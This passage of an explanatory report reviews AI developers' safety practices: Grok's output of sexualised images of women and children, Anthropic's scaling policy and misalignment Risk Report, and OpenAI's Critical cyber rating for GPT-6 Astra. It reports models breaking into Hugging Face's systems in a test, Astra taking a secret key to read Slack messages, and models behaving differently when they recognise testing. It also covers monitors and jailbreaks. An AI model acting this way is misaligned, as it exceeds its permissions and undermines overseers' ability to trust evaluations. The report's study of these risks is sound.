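| New York Times | 525,000 images posted 1–7 January | At least 41% sexualised women, or 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images in nine days |
| CCDH | 20,000 images posted 29 December–8 January | 65% sexualised adults or children, or about 3 million of 4.6 million images in eleven days |
| AI Forensics | Images from 50,000 posts, 25 December–1 January | 53% showed people in "minimal attire" |

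The first two estimates are compatible, since the Times counted only women and chose a conservative figure, while CCDH used a broad definition that included swimwear. CCDH also cautioned that it had not examined the original photographs or established consent, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Its estimate of 3 million therefore includes an unknown number of pictures that adults made of themselves.

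Consent cannot justify sexualised images of children. CCDH found 101 such images in its sample and estimated a total of more than 23,000. Because the count is small, sampling error alone gives the estimate a 95% range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Mistakes about age could move the figure further in either direction, but are unlikely to move it far enough to make the problem minor.

### xAI's restrictions and its explanation

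In early January, Grok's account posted that it had found "lapses in safeguards" and was fixing them, and news outlets quoted it. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) pointed out that the account had posted a longer "apology" only because a user had asked for one. xAI itself had acknowledged nothing. A chatbot will write an apology or a denial on request, so neither is evidence of what its maker knows.

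xAI's first reply to the press was "legacy media lies", as Salvaggio (2026), in *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Fiasco*, notes. X's safety team then warned that people who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. This treated the affair as misconduct by users.

On 8 January, X limited image creation through Grok's account to paying customers. The number of images fell sharply, although critics complained that the company was now charging for the abuse. About a week later, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, X introduced rules that stopped all users worldwide from having Grok's account alter pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. X also promised to block the generation of such images from scratch, but only in places where they are illegal.

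The mid-January rules left large gaps. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account now ignored most requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that users could still make sexual content privately in Grok's app and on its website. X was also slow to remove existing pictures. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Even after X deleted a post, anyone with the image's URL could still open the image.

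Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". He said the program would refuse to make anything illegal and that the company would immediately fix the bug if "adversarial hacking" produced something unexpected. The first statement could be true, but it doesn't address CCDH's count, which included sexualised pictures of children whether or not the children were naked. Hacking is hard to reconcile with the millions of pictures made in nine days. Attackers who bypass a safeguard may get a few hundred pictures, but that volume suggests the feature was doing what ordinary users asked.

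### xAI's safety staff and published tests

xAI had published some safety documents before the affair. Norman Mu, who led a safety team there, listed its first official Risk Management Framework and first model cards among the team's achievements in a farewell message that a post on DEV Community quotes. The framework concentrates on catastrophic misuse, such as help with biological weapons, and on loss of control. Neither the Post nor the Times cites any published xAI test of the editing feature.

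For most of 2025, the AI safety team had two or three people, according to two of the Post's sources, while rivals had dozens in similar roles. The comparison is a little unfair for this failure, since the team's job was to prevent major harms such as cyberweapons, and X had its own safety staff. Still, few people were in a position to object. Three of the senior employees responsible for product safety, AI safety and model behaviour announced in early December that they were leaving, the same month the editing tools arrived on X.

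Former staff have made harsher claims. Futurism's *Safety Last* quotes one who told The Verge anonymously that there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company". Devin Kim, a former engineer, alleges in a lawsuit that xAI fired him in September 2025 shortly before he was due to present safety concerns to its leaders. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reported the lawsuit, which gives only Kim's side. After the scandal, xAI advertised new safety jobs, including one for building models that detect abusive content.

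Management also had a commercial reason to keep the feature open. Musk had been promoting "user active seconds", a measure of how long people spend talking to Grok. Average daily downloads of the app from 1 to 19 January were 72% higher than in the same part of December.

### What the authorities have done

Nearly a year later, the main investigations in Europe have produced no penalty. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, opened its case on 12 January 2026. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), updated in October, shows the case still open, with no provisional finding against X. Ofcom did find that some unverified accounts could reach pornography on X under certain conditions. This fault was not directly related to the Grok reports, and X fixed it. Ofcom then set aside the question of whether X had met its duties to protect children from harmful content,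 and concentrated on illegal material, including intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material. It can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office has a separate investigation.

The European Commission started its case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. According to *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission will examine whether X assessed Grok's functions before adding them to the platform and submitted a report, as the law requires for changes with a critical effect on risk. This question concerns the product more than the model, because a developer could test Grok thoroughly in isolation and still fail to consider the risks of it answering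 in public on a network full of other people's photographs.

Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that Grok belonged in the reports because it is either part of X's service or a related system. The Commission had not decided the case when she wrote on 3 December.

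California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in January and sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter on the 16th, demanding that it stop the creation and distribution of the images. In February he told Reuters that the company had deflected responsibility and continued to let paying subscribers generate some sexual content, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*. His office was still seeking confirmation that the conduct had stopped.

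Virginia and Oregon sued X and SpaceX on 23 November, Barmann (2026) reported in *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*. SpaceX is a defendant because it has since bought xAI. The states allege that the company deliberately removed safeguards from the image generator, and they are seeking damages and stronger protections, according to Focal News' *Virginia and Oregon Sue SpaceX Over Grok's Sexualized Imagery* (2026). The company replied that it condemns such content and will pursue bad actors.

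The European Union has also amended its AI Act, which since 2 December 2026 has banned systems made to produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026) explained when negotiators reached the deal in May that the ban extends to systems that companies put on the market without reasonable safety measures against such images. A developer therefore can't escape it by saying that its editing tool had another purpose. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new rule more than it needed to enforce its existing ones.

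### Better filters or fewer requests

A filter's error rate matters less if few people can make harmful requests. Sora 2's filters missed 1.6% of sexual content using someone's likeness. Filters with that error rate would have let through about 29,000 of the 1.8 million sexualised pictures of women that the Times counted over nine days. The comparison is rough, because the two sets of images and the definitions differ, but it shows why a good test score would not have been enough for a tool that let anyone edit photographs of anyone. If Grok had altered a photograph only with the permission of the person in it, most of those requests would have failed before reaching a filter.

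Rules about who may use a feature have their own weaknesses. X's paywall greatly reduced the number of images, but paying customers could still make them. OpenAI's consent rules protected living people better than dead ones, and became easier to evade when the company started accepting an uploader's word about consent. Filters are still needed to stop people who get past the rules, and consent checks can do little about a harmful video that shows no real person.

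Testers can examine the filters and the rules together by testing the finished product. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, did this with Grok in January 2026. It tested the app, the website and the X account separately, which matters because X's restrictions on the account did not extend to the app or website. Its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated the overall risk "Unacceptable".

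OpenAI has moved in a similar direction with its image generator. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5* system card describes how OpenAI studies harms from real use and judges outputs more by the risk of actual harm than by whether they match a list of forbidden categories. OpenAI also runs several sets of tests for the higher-risk categories involving minors. Evidence from real use comes too late to protect the first people a new feature harms, so a developer still has to consider whose photographs strangers will put into a photo editor before launching it.

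## Claude: capability thresholds, risk reports and delayed releases

Anthropic scores highest for disclosure in the Future of Life Institute's index. It publishes long assessments of the risks from its Claude models and states which officers must approve them. But in February 2026 it dropped its best-known safety promise, to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Much now depends on the judgement of the officers who approve the assessments.

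### Four thresholds and two standards

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, sets four capability thresholds. A model reaches one of them if it could plausibly do any of the following:

- significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a chemical or biological weapon that could cause catastrophic damage
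- stand in for one of the few hundred or so leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon of this kind
- commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely, in a setting where people rely on the model heavily and give it wide access
- replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress by automating research

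The policy does not distinguish between kinds of content. It treats help with a weapon the same whether the user types a question or uploads a photograph of laboratory equipment, so an argument that the safeguards work has to cover both.

For each threshold, Anthropic describes what it plans to do itself and what it thinks every frontier developer should do. The industry-wide standard is often tougher. For automated research, a developer would have to make a strong argument that a malicious insider, even the chief executive, would get little help from its models in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan at that level includes ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development work, and AI systems that search those logs for problems. The company says it cannot commit to the industry-wide standard on its own.

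### Who writes the assessment and who signs it

Anthropic's main assessment is the Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. Its specialists study the evidence and write a draft. Other employees then look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and Anthropic usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments. The report and the internal feedback go to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether the company's plans to develop or release models can go ahead.

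| Person or body | Main powers under the policy |
|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Officer | Approves Risk Reports with the chief executive; approves relevant development and release decisions; interprets the policy; handles reports of violations |
| Chief executive | Approves Risk Reports with the officer; proposes changes to the policy with the officer |
| Board of directors | Approves changes to the policy; must approve a Risk Report that relies heavily on comparisons with rivals |
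| Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board | Must also approve a Risk Report of that kind; can demand an outside review; approves the choice of outside reviewers; advises on changes to the policy |

The board and the trust usually receive the report only after Amodei and the officer have approved it. The policy gives them no vote at that stage, and it does not cover disagreements between Amodei and the officer.

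The board and trust get a vote when Anthropic's case depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that its models add little to the danger rivals' models already pose. Google DeepMind's framework also allows this argument. A company could easily abuse it, so requiring extra approval makes sense. Anthropic must also publish what it knows about its competitors' models and safeguards, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

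Employees are another check. At least 200 of them receive the complete Risk Report, and the rest of the staff with regular clearance get a version with few cuts. Until July, all staff with regular clearance were entitled to the complete report. Staff can report suspected violations anonymously, and at least one board member must receive any complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic also promises not to use contracts to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly.

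About once a year, an outside organisation checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether it reached the right conclusions. The policy requires an outside review of a Risk Report's content only if the trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and omits so much that the public can't judge it.

Anthropic does not write a Risk Report for every model. It publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than any whose severe risks it has already analysed in public. It also publishes one within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway research. Anthropic can therefore release a slightly more capable model with only a system card, and it decides which differences count as significant.

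### The promise to pause

The first edition of the policy, in 2023, had a simpler rule. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it defined levels of ability and the protections each one required, which Anthropic called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). If the company couldn't put those protections in place before a model reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment.

Anthropic replaced this rule in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. It argued that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one careful company paused while the others carried on, it said, the least careful would set the pace, and the paused company would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

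Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models past the automated-research threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. It will also delay if all competitors with such models can make that argument and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it will often not know enough about its competitors to tell whether either situation applies.

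In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account of the change, Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, expected some people to be upset that the company was moving away from "hard commitments", but pointed out that it had always been able to revise the policy. Anthropic had said in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replied that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

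A company can reserve the right to change a promise and still mislead people if it lets them treat the promise as firm. The old rule also gave outsiders two things to check: whether a model had reached a level and whether the listed protections were in place. The new policy instead calls for a "strong argument", and Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree about what counts as one.

Anthropic had loosened the policy before. In its public log of changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that in the first year it finished one round of tests three days late, and that some tests didn't use basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. It then extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six, saying that the shorter deadline led to rushed work. The change was reasonable, because rushed tests can miss dangerous abilities, but it also relaxed a deadline that the company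 had failed to meet.

### Releasing Claude Opus 4 without a clear answer

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, known as ASL-3, because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for biological weapons, although it had not established this.

The decision followed from the second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which applied from October 2024 to February 2026. It let a model keep the ordinary ASL-2 protections only if its abilities were sufficiently far from the thresholds, so an unclear result had the same practical effect as a positive one. Before October 2024, Anthropic had relied on tests it specified in advance. It changed this approach because fixed tests could miss new risks or flag a model well before it was dangerous.

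It can make sense to add protections before knowing whether a model is dangerous. Let *p* be the chance that it is, *L* the harm it would then do without protections, *e* the share of that harm the protections would prevent, and *C* their cost. The protections are worth having if *p* × *e* × *L* is greater than *C*. If the harm would be 1,000 times the cost, perfect protections are worthwhile when the chance of danger is above 0.1%, and protections that prevent half the harm are worthwhile when it is above 0.2%. Nobody can measure these quantities precisely for biological weapons, but the possible harm is so large that even a small chance of danger can justify protections.

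In October 2024 Anthropic had described the protections it was planning for this level. For misuse, it planned four layers:

- controls on who can use the model, with some exceptions for users it has vetted
- classifiers that check each request, and check the answer while the model is still writing it
- slower monitoring afterwards, in which a cheap model scans conversations and passes suspicious ones to a stronger model
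- a rapid response to new jailbreaks, including retraining the classifiers

Anthropic also planned to make the model's weights harder to steal, for example by requiring more than one person to authorise access. In the month it released Opus 4, however, it narrowed this security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. It argued that the weapons danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from a jailbreak than from a theft. This argument is sensible for amateurs using chatbots, but Anthropic lowered the standard just before it needed to apply it.

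The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the gap lasted eleven months, from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these safeguards, until April 2026. That is about 400,000 exchanges a day. Contractors are a smaller and better-known group than the public, so the gap was probably less dangerous than the same failure on Claude's website would have been. It was still a serious lapse, because the filters were central to the case for releasing the models at all.

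Anthropic has faced similar uncertainty in other areas. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force for automated AI research, but wrote that this was getting harder to rule out and that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as crossing the threshold would have required.

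A company can also deal with uncertainty by limiting who gets the model, as Anthropic did with the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Its policy has set different requirements for different groups of users since October 2024. Under the rules introduced then, safeguards for a general release had to withstand intensive red teaming, while for sufficiently trusted users Anthropic could use a combination of access controls and monitoring. Trusted access lets vetted researchers do work that filters might otherwise block, but safety then depends on good vetting and on those users protecting their accounts.

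None of the current policy's four thresholds covers cyberattacks, which both OpenAI and Google DeepMind include in their frameworks. Even exceptional hacking ability in a Claude model would not by itself trigger the policy's protections, although Anthropic can still choose to add them.

### The argument of the August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covers the company's models up to 15 July, including Model 2, which Anthropic has not released and does not plan to. It is the second such report and runs to 186 pages, in which Anthropic mainly argues that the remaining risks are low rather than listing test scores.

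Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its makers did not intend, from "very low" in February to "low". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the rating for known chemical and biological weapons also worsened because of the gap in the filters, but no further than "low". The rating for automated research stayed at "low", though the company seemed less sure of it.

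#### Misalignment

The misalignment section is the most formal part of the report. Misalignment could cause a catastrophe only if a model had harmful aims and could act on them unnoticed, and Anthropic's safeguards also failed. The company makes eight claims that together are meant to show that this combination is improbable.

It first claims that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly. It then considers possible faults in a model's aims. It expects little harm from known faults, or from hidden faults that appear only in certain situations. It considers it very unlikely that a model has a severe hidden fault that affects its behaviour in every situation.

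Anthropic also thinks its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe caused by a fault that was known or limited to certain situations, but would be only "somewhat likely" to help if a model had a hidden fault that affected everything it did. Its remaining two claims are that it has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong, and that there is little risk of somebody deliberately engineering a misaligned model.

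Because the safeguards are weakest against a hidden fault that affects everything, the conclusion depends heavily on the claim that no model has one. Anthropic supports this claim with four kinds of evidence:

- its experience with earlier Claude models
- its experience with training processes that people designed adversarially
- an examination of how it trained the models in the report
- its alignment assessment of those models

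Anthropic describes what each of these four kinds of evidence shows in fairly modest terms, such as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but concludes from them together that such a fault is "very unlikely". That is legitimate if the four are reasonably independent. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 20% chance of a fault, or odds of 1 to 4, and each kind of evidence divides the odds by three. Four independent kinds would lower the odds to 1 to 324, or about 0.3%. If they all share one weakness and together count as a single piece of evidence, the odds fall only to 1 to 12, or about 8%.

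The alignment assessment and much of the experience with earlier models may share a weakness, because a model that recognises when it is being tested could behave well in every test. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its argument. It also warns that models may be better at acting covertly than it believes, and that their abilities and tendencies could change suddenly as they grow.

The evidence on safeguards mostly concerns Anthropic's internal use of Claude, which the company thinks is more likely to lead to a catastrophe than customers' use. Automated monitors review what Claude has done inside the company. Other measures can stop an action before it takes effect, including sandboxes, reviews of code changes, and classifiers that block certain behaviour. Reviewing a log the next day may be enough if staff can undo the harm, but not if the harm is irreversible.

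Anthropic also had Claude review the misalignment assessment. This is an easy way to find mistakes in a long document, but Claude's opinion can't count for much in deciding whether Claude can be trusted.

#### Automated research and weapons

The case on automated research is less formal and relies more on what Anthropic has observed in its own work. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code Anthropic merges into its products and systems. The company believes AI has made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

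The threshold concerns the pace of AI progress rather than the speed of individual researchers, so even research that moved twice as fast might not cross it. Doubling the pace of progress means fitting two years' worth into one. If improvements in computing power and algorithms normally multiply the effective scale of AI training by nine in a year, doubling that pace would multiply it by 81 (nine times nine).

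In July Anthropic clarified that a model would not cross the threshold if AI were merely keeping progress steady while other sources of progress slowed. Anthropic reasoned that the threshold should apply to runaway acceleration, whereas a steady trend might simply continue. AI could therefore be doing most of the work of improving AI without crossing the threshold.

According to ai.rud.is, fixed tests no longer help much with this question, because Claude's scores on the best of them have reached the ceiling. The judgement therefore depends on Anthropic's view of its own productivity. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, but finds it plausible that the models had crossed the early warning threshold.

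On weapons, the report gives an example of why Anthropic's new approach has some value. The company itself disclosed the eleven-month gap in its filters, even though this made its rating worse. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi, who had accused Anthropic of breaking its promises in February, admitted having been sceptical of such reports but called this one a "moderately positive update overall", provided that the company was not leaving out the worst, which readers of only the public version can't check.

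### The delays announced in November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced several measures to slow Anthropic's work or make it safer. They apply to different stages of a model's life cycle, though news headlines tended to conflate them.

Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as writing that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require." The quoted passage does not include model names or scores. Anthropic also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, limiting its use while staff continued testing and strengthened their monitoring.

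Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the quality of its alignment. No incident prompted the delay, according to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei said the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

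The last measure is an experimental waiting period. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) also proposed legislation to limit how fast AI systems can improve their successors. He suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for all frontier developers, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

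The 14-day rule leaves some room for interpretation. Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier, and it may still use such a model for safety research during the wait. Safety and capabilities work can overlap, for instance when engineers build a better way to check a model's answers and then use it in training.

#### How much time the delays buy

According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By contrast, Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, but thought this figure slightly too low.

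The estimate is so small because Anthropic's research continues during the six weeks. Staff can use any better methods they find when training starts, so the company recovers most of the lost time. A waiting period has a larger effect if the company repeats it with every new model, because each wait slows the process by which one model helps to build the next.

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to examine waiting periods, so their estimates are not independent of the project's.

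| Measure | Lifland's median estimate | Gould and Bostock's estimate for superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities | Not given |
| 14-day wait after each model | About 2 weeks for fully automated AI research; about 4 weeks for automation of nearly all white-collar work | 37 days |
| Longer wait after each model | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months, for a wait of 60–90 days | 126 days, for a wait of 60 days |

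These forecasts are highly uncertain, as Lifland acknowledges for the longer waits. The estimates for the 14-day wait also assume that Anthropic keeps the wait throughout a period of rapid AI progress, but the company has promised only an experiment.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day offer hopelessly inadequate. He imagines that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from extremely capable AI. Even if every wait delayed the company by a full 14 days, the total would be 84 days. The modelled delay is shorter because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

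The two-to-three-day figure doesn't show whether the training delay was worthwhile, because Anthropic said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment before training began. Six weeks of work on securing the weights could be valuable even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same date. Nolan reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. Those transfers may matter more than the delay, since they could outlast it.

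Outsiders still have trouble telling how much the company gave up. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would be so egregious that an employee would expose it. Investors did not seem worried about the cost, as Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened.

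## GPT-6 Astra: releasing a model rated Critical for cyberattacks

Anthropic said that no incident had prompted its training delay in November 2026, but OpenAI had paused some of its training that summer because one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking test. Around the same time, OpenAI found that another model, GPT-6 Astra, might be good enough at cyberattacks to reach the highest level in its safety policy. It announced this on 7 August and released Astra less than four weeks later.

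### High, Critical and who decides

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, tracks model capabilities in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. It dropped the persuasion category and the low and medium ratings that OpenAI had used for GPT-4o, leaving two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and Critical if it could open a new route to such harm with no ready precedent. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which is far above the 50 deaths or $1 billion that OpenAI uses elsewhere.

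For cyberattacks, the thresholds depend partly on how well defended the target is. "Hardened" systems have extra protections against attack.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do (either is enough) | Automate whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or automate the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal |
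| During development | Security controls, plus safeguards against misaligned actions before large-scale internal use | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguard and security standards for this level |
| Before release | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm | The same, on top of the safeguards during development |

OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance as a sign that a model may have reached High or Critical. Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of company leaders. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs deeper study. A Safeguards Report then describes the routes to severe harm, which protections address each route, how well they work and how much risk remains. The group can recommend release, ask for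 more testing or find the protections inadequate.

The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision. Leadership also appoints the group's members and chair, can reject the group's advice, and can decide without waiting for it. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand information and review decisions, and the board can reverse those decisions. The board is therefore the only check on the chief executive in this process, but OpenAI can release a model without the board's approval.

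OpenAI can lower its requirements if a rival releases a model rated High or Critical without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to show that they are stronger. Google DeepMind and Anthropic allow similar reasoning. OpenAI justified releasing Astra by arguing that the model's safeguards were sufficient, and did not use this clause.

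### Four weeks in August

OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, and published the finding the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had rated none of its earlier models above High, including Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. It also began monitoring all use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing.

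On 18 August OpenAI announced a broader pause. It had stopped about two weeks of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well, and had put its largest training run on hold. The pause followed the Hugging Face break-in and covered some of Astra's training, although Astra was not involved in the break-in.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said the document, most of which dated from 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said nobody had been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because the company had underestimated it. OpenAI now required monitoring in all reinforcement learning for models at least as capable as Sol. The monitors checked every token (a small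 piece of text) that a model produced and were meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. They increased the computing power needed by about 20%, a substantial amount for a company already short of it.

OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August. Four days later, in its *Path to Astra* (2026), the company formally rated Astra Critical, the first of its models to get that rating, and declared the safeguards good enough for release. OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, it promised access to paying ChatGPT users and outside developers over the following days.

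### How OpenAI reached the rating

OpenAI evaluated Astra using automated tests, long experiments on real software and an outside assessment. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages, Astra scored 100% even at its lowest reasoning setting. OpenAI suspected the model had seen some of the answers in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead.

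OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In another test, which involved working out how programs function without seeing their source code, Astra solved 99.2% of the challenges within four attempts, compared with 68.7% for Sol.

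The Critical threshold requires a model to find unknown flaws without human help, so OpenAI also gave Astra real, widely used software to attack in a laboratory. Astra had the source code, standard research tools and up to 64 subagents to work on parts of the task. Human experts supervised for safety but could not suggest ideas. Astra had a working attack on a browser after 29 hours, but the experts then discovered that the test version lacked some of the real product's protections. Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user account.

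Irregular, an outside security company, also found large gains. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, while Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

This result does not fit neatly with a threshold that refers to "many" hardened systems. The two sides may have allowed different amounts of time and computing, or meant different things by "hardened", and OpenAI's framework does not define "many". OpenAI could have cited Irregular's result to avoid its own rule and rate Astra High, but it chose the stricter rating of Critical.

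Astra's rating for biology was lower. OpenAI already treated the model as High, and used four tests to look for signs of Critical ability, mostly by asking it to predict the results of laboratory experiments. Astra scored below the cutoff on all four, and its closest result was 0.528 against a cutoff of 0.600. OpenAI calls these cutoffs preliminary. It also retired an older test, partly because a label left in the test software had let some versions of the model work out how many correct answers each question had. In AI research, Astra fixed about 78% of a set of real bugs from OpenAI's experiments, which was below the cutoff for High.

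### Protections against users and against the model

OpenAI wanted to prevent severe cyber harm, whether from a malicious person using Astra for an attack or from Astra taking actions nobody had authorised.

OpenAI trained the model to resist jailbreaks by malicious users. On a set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Other protections, including classifiers that check conversations as they happen, are meant to catch the rest. OpenAI also made the model refuse more for accounts it considers risky, and gave its monitors more context about those users, because someone can split an attack into harmless-looking requests. At first it let only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced security work, and it planned to extend this access to a program for defenders called Daybreak Blue.

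OpenAI relied mainly on training to prevent Astra from taking unauthorised actions, with monitoring as a second layer. Automated monitors examine Astra's reasoning and actions whenever it uses tools, and can stop a task. Users of ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, may then be able to review the action. For developers using Astra through the API, the task just stops. OpenAI warned that the monitors would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to security.

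The company had already tried similar monitoring on its own staff's use of Astra. It also encrypted saved copies of the model and required Astra models to pass alignment tests and go through a period of restricted use before staff could use them widely as coding agents.

### Half as many serious flags

To estimate how Astra would behave at work, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to Codex. For each task, it kept the earlier conversation and had both Astra and Sol produce the next turn. Another model simulated the tools so nothing could damage a real system. A monitor scored the behaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval or switching off a monitoring system.

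Astra received 34 flags at level 3, or about one for every 1,600 tasks, and Sol received 73. Neither model received a level 4 flag, which is for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. If the flags were independent, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 30% to 69% after allowing for chance, so Astra was very probably better on this measure. But it still made serious mistakes. For example, when a user asked it to investigate duplicate notifications, it took a secret key from a running service and used the key to read Slack messages. Astra was also flagged more often than Sol for searching for passwords and keys.

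The simulation was fairly realistic. When a judging model had to pick the real record from a pair, it wrongly picked Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected for a perfect imitation. However, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. To check whether this explained the improvement, OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model showed such awareness. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol on the rest.

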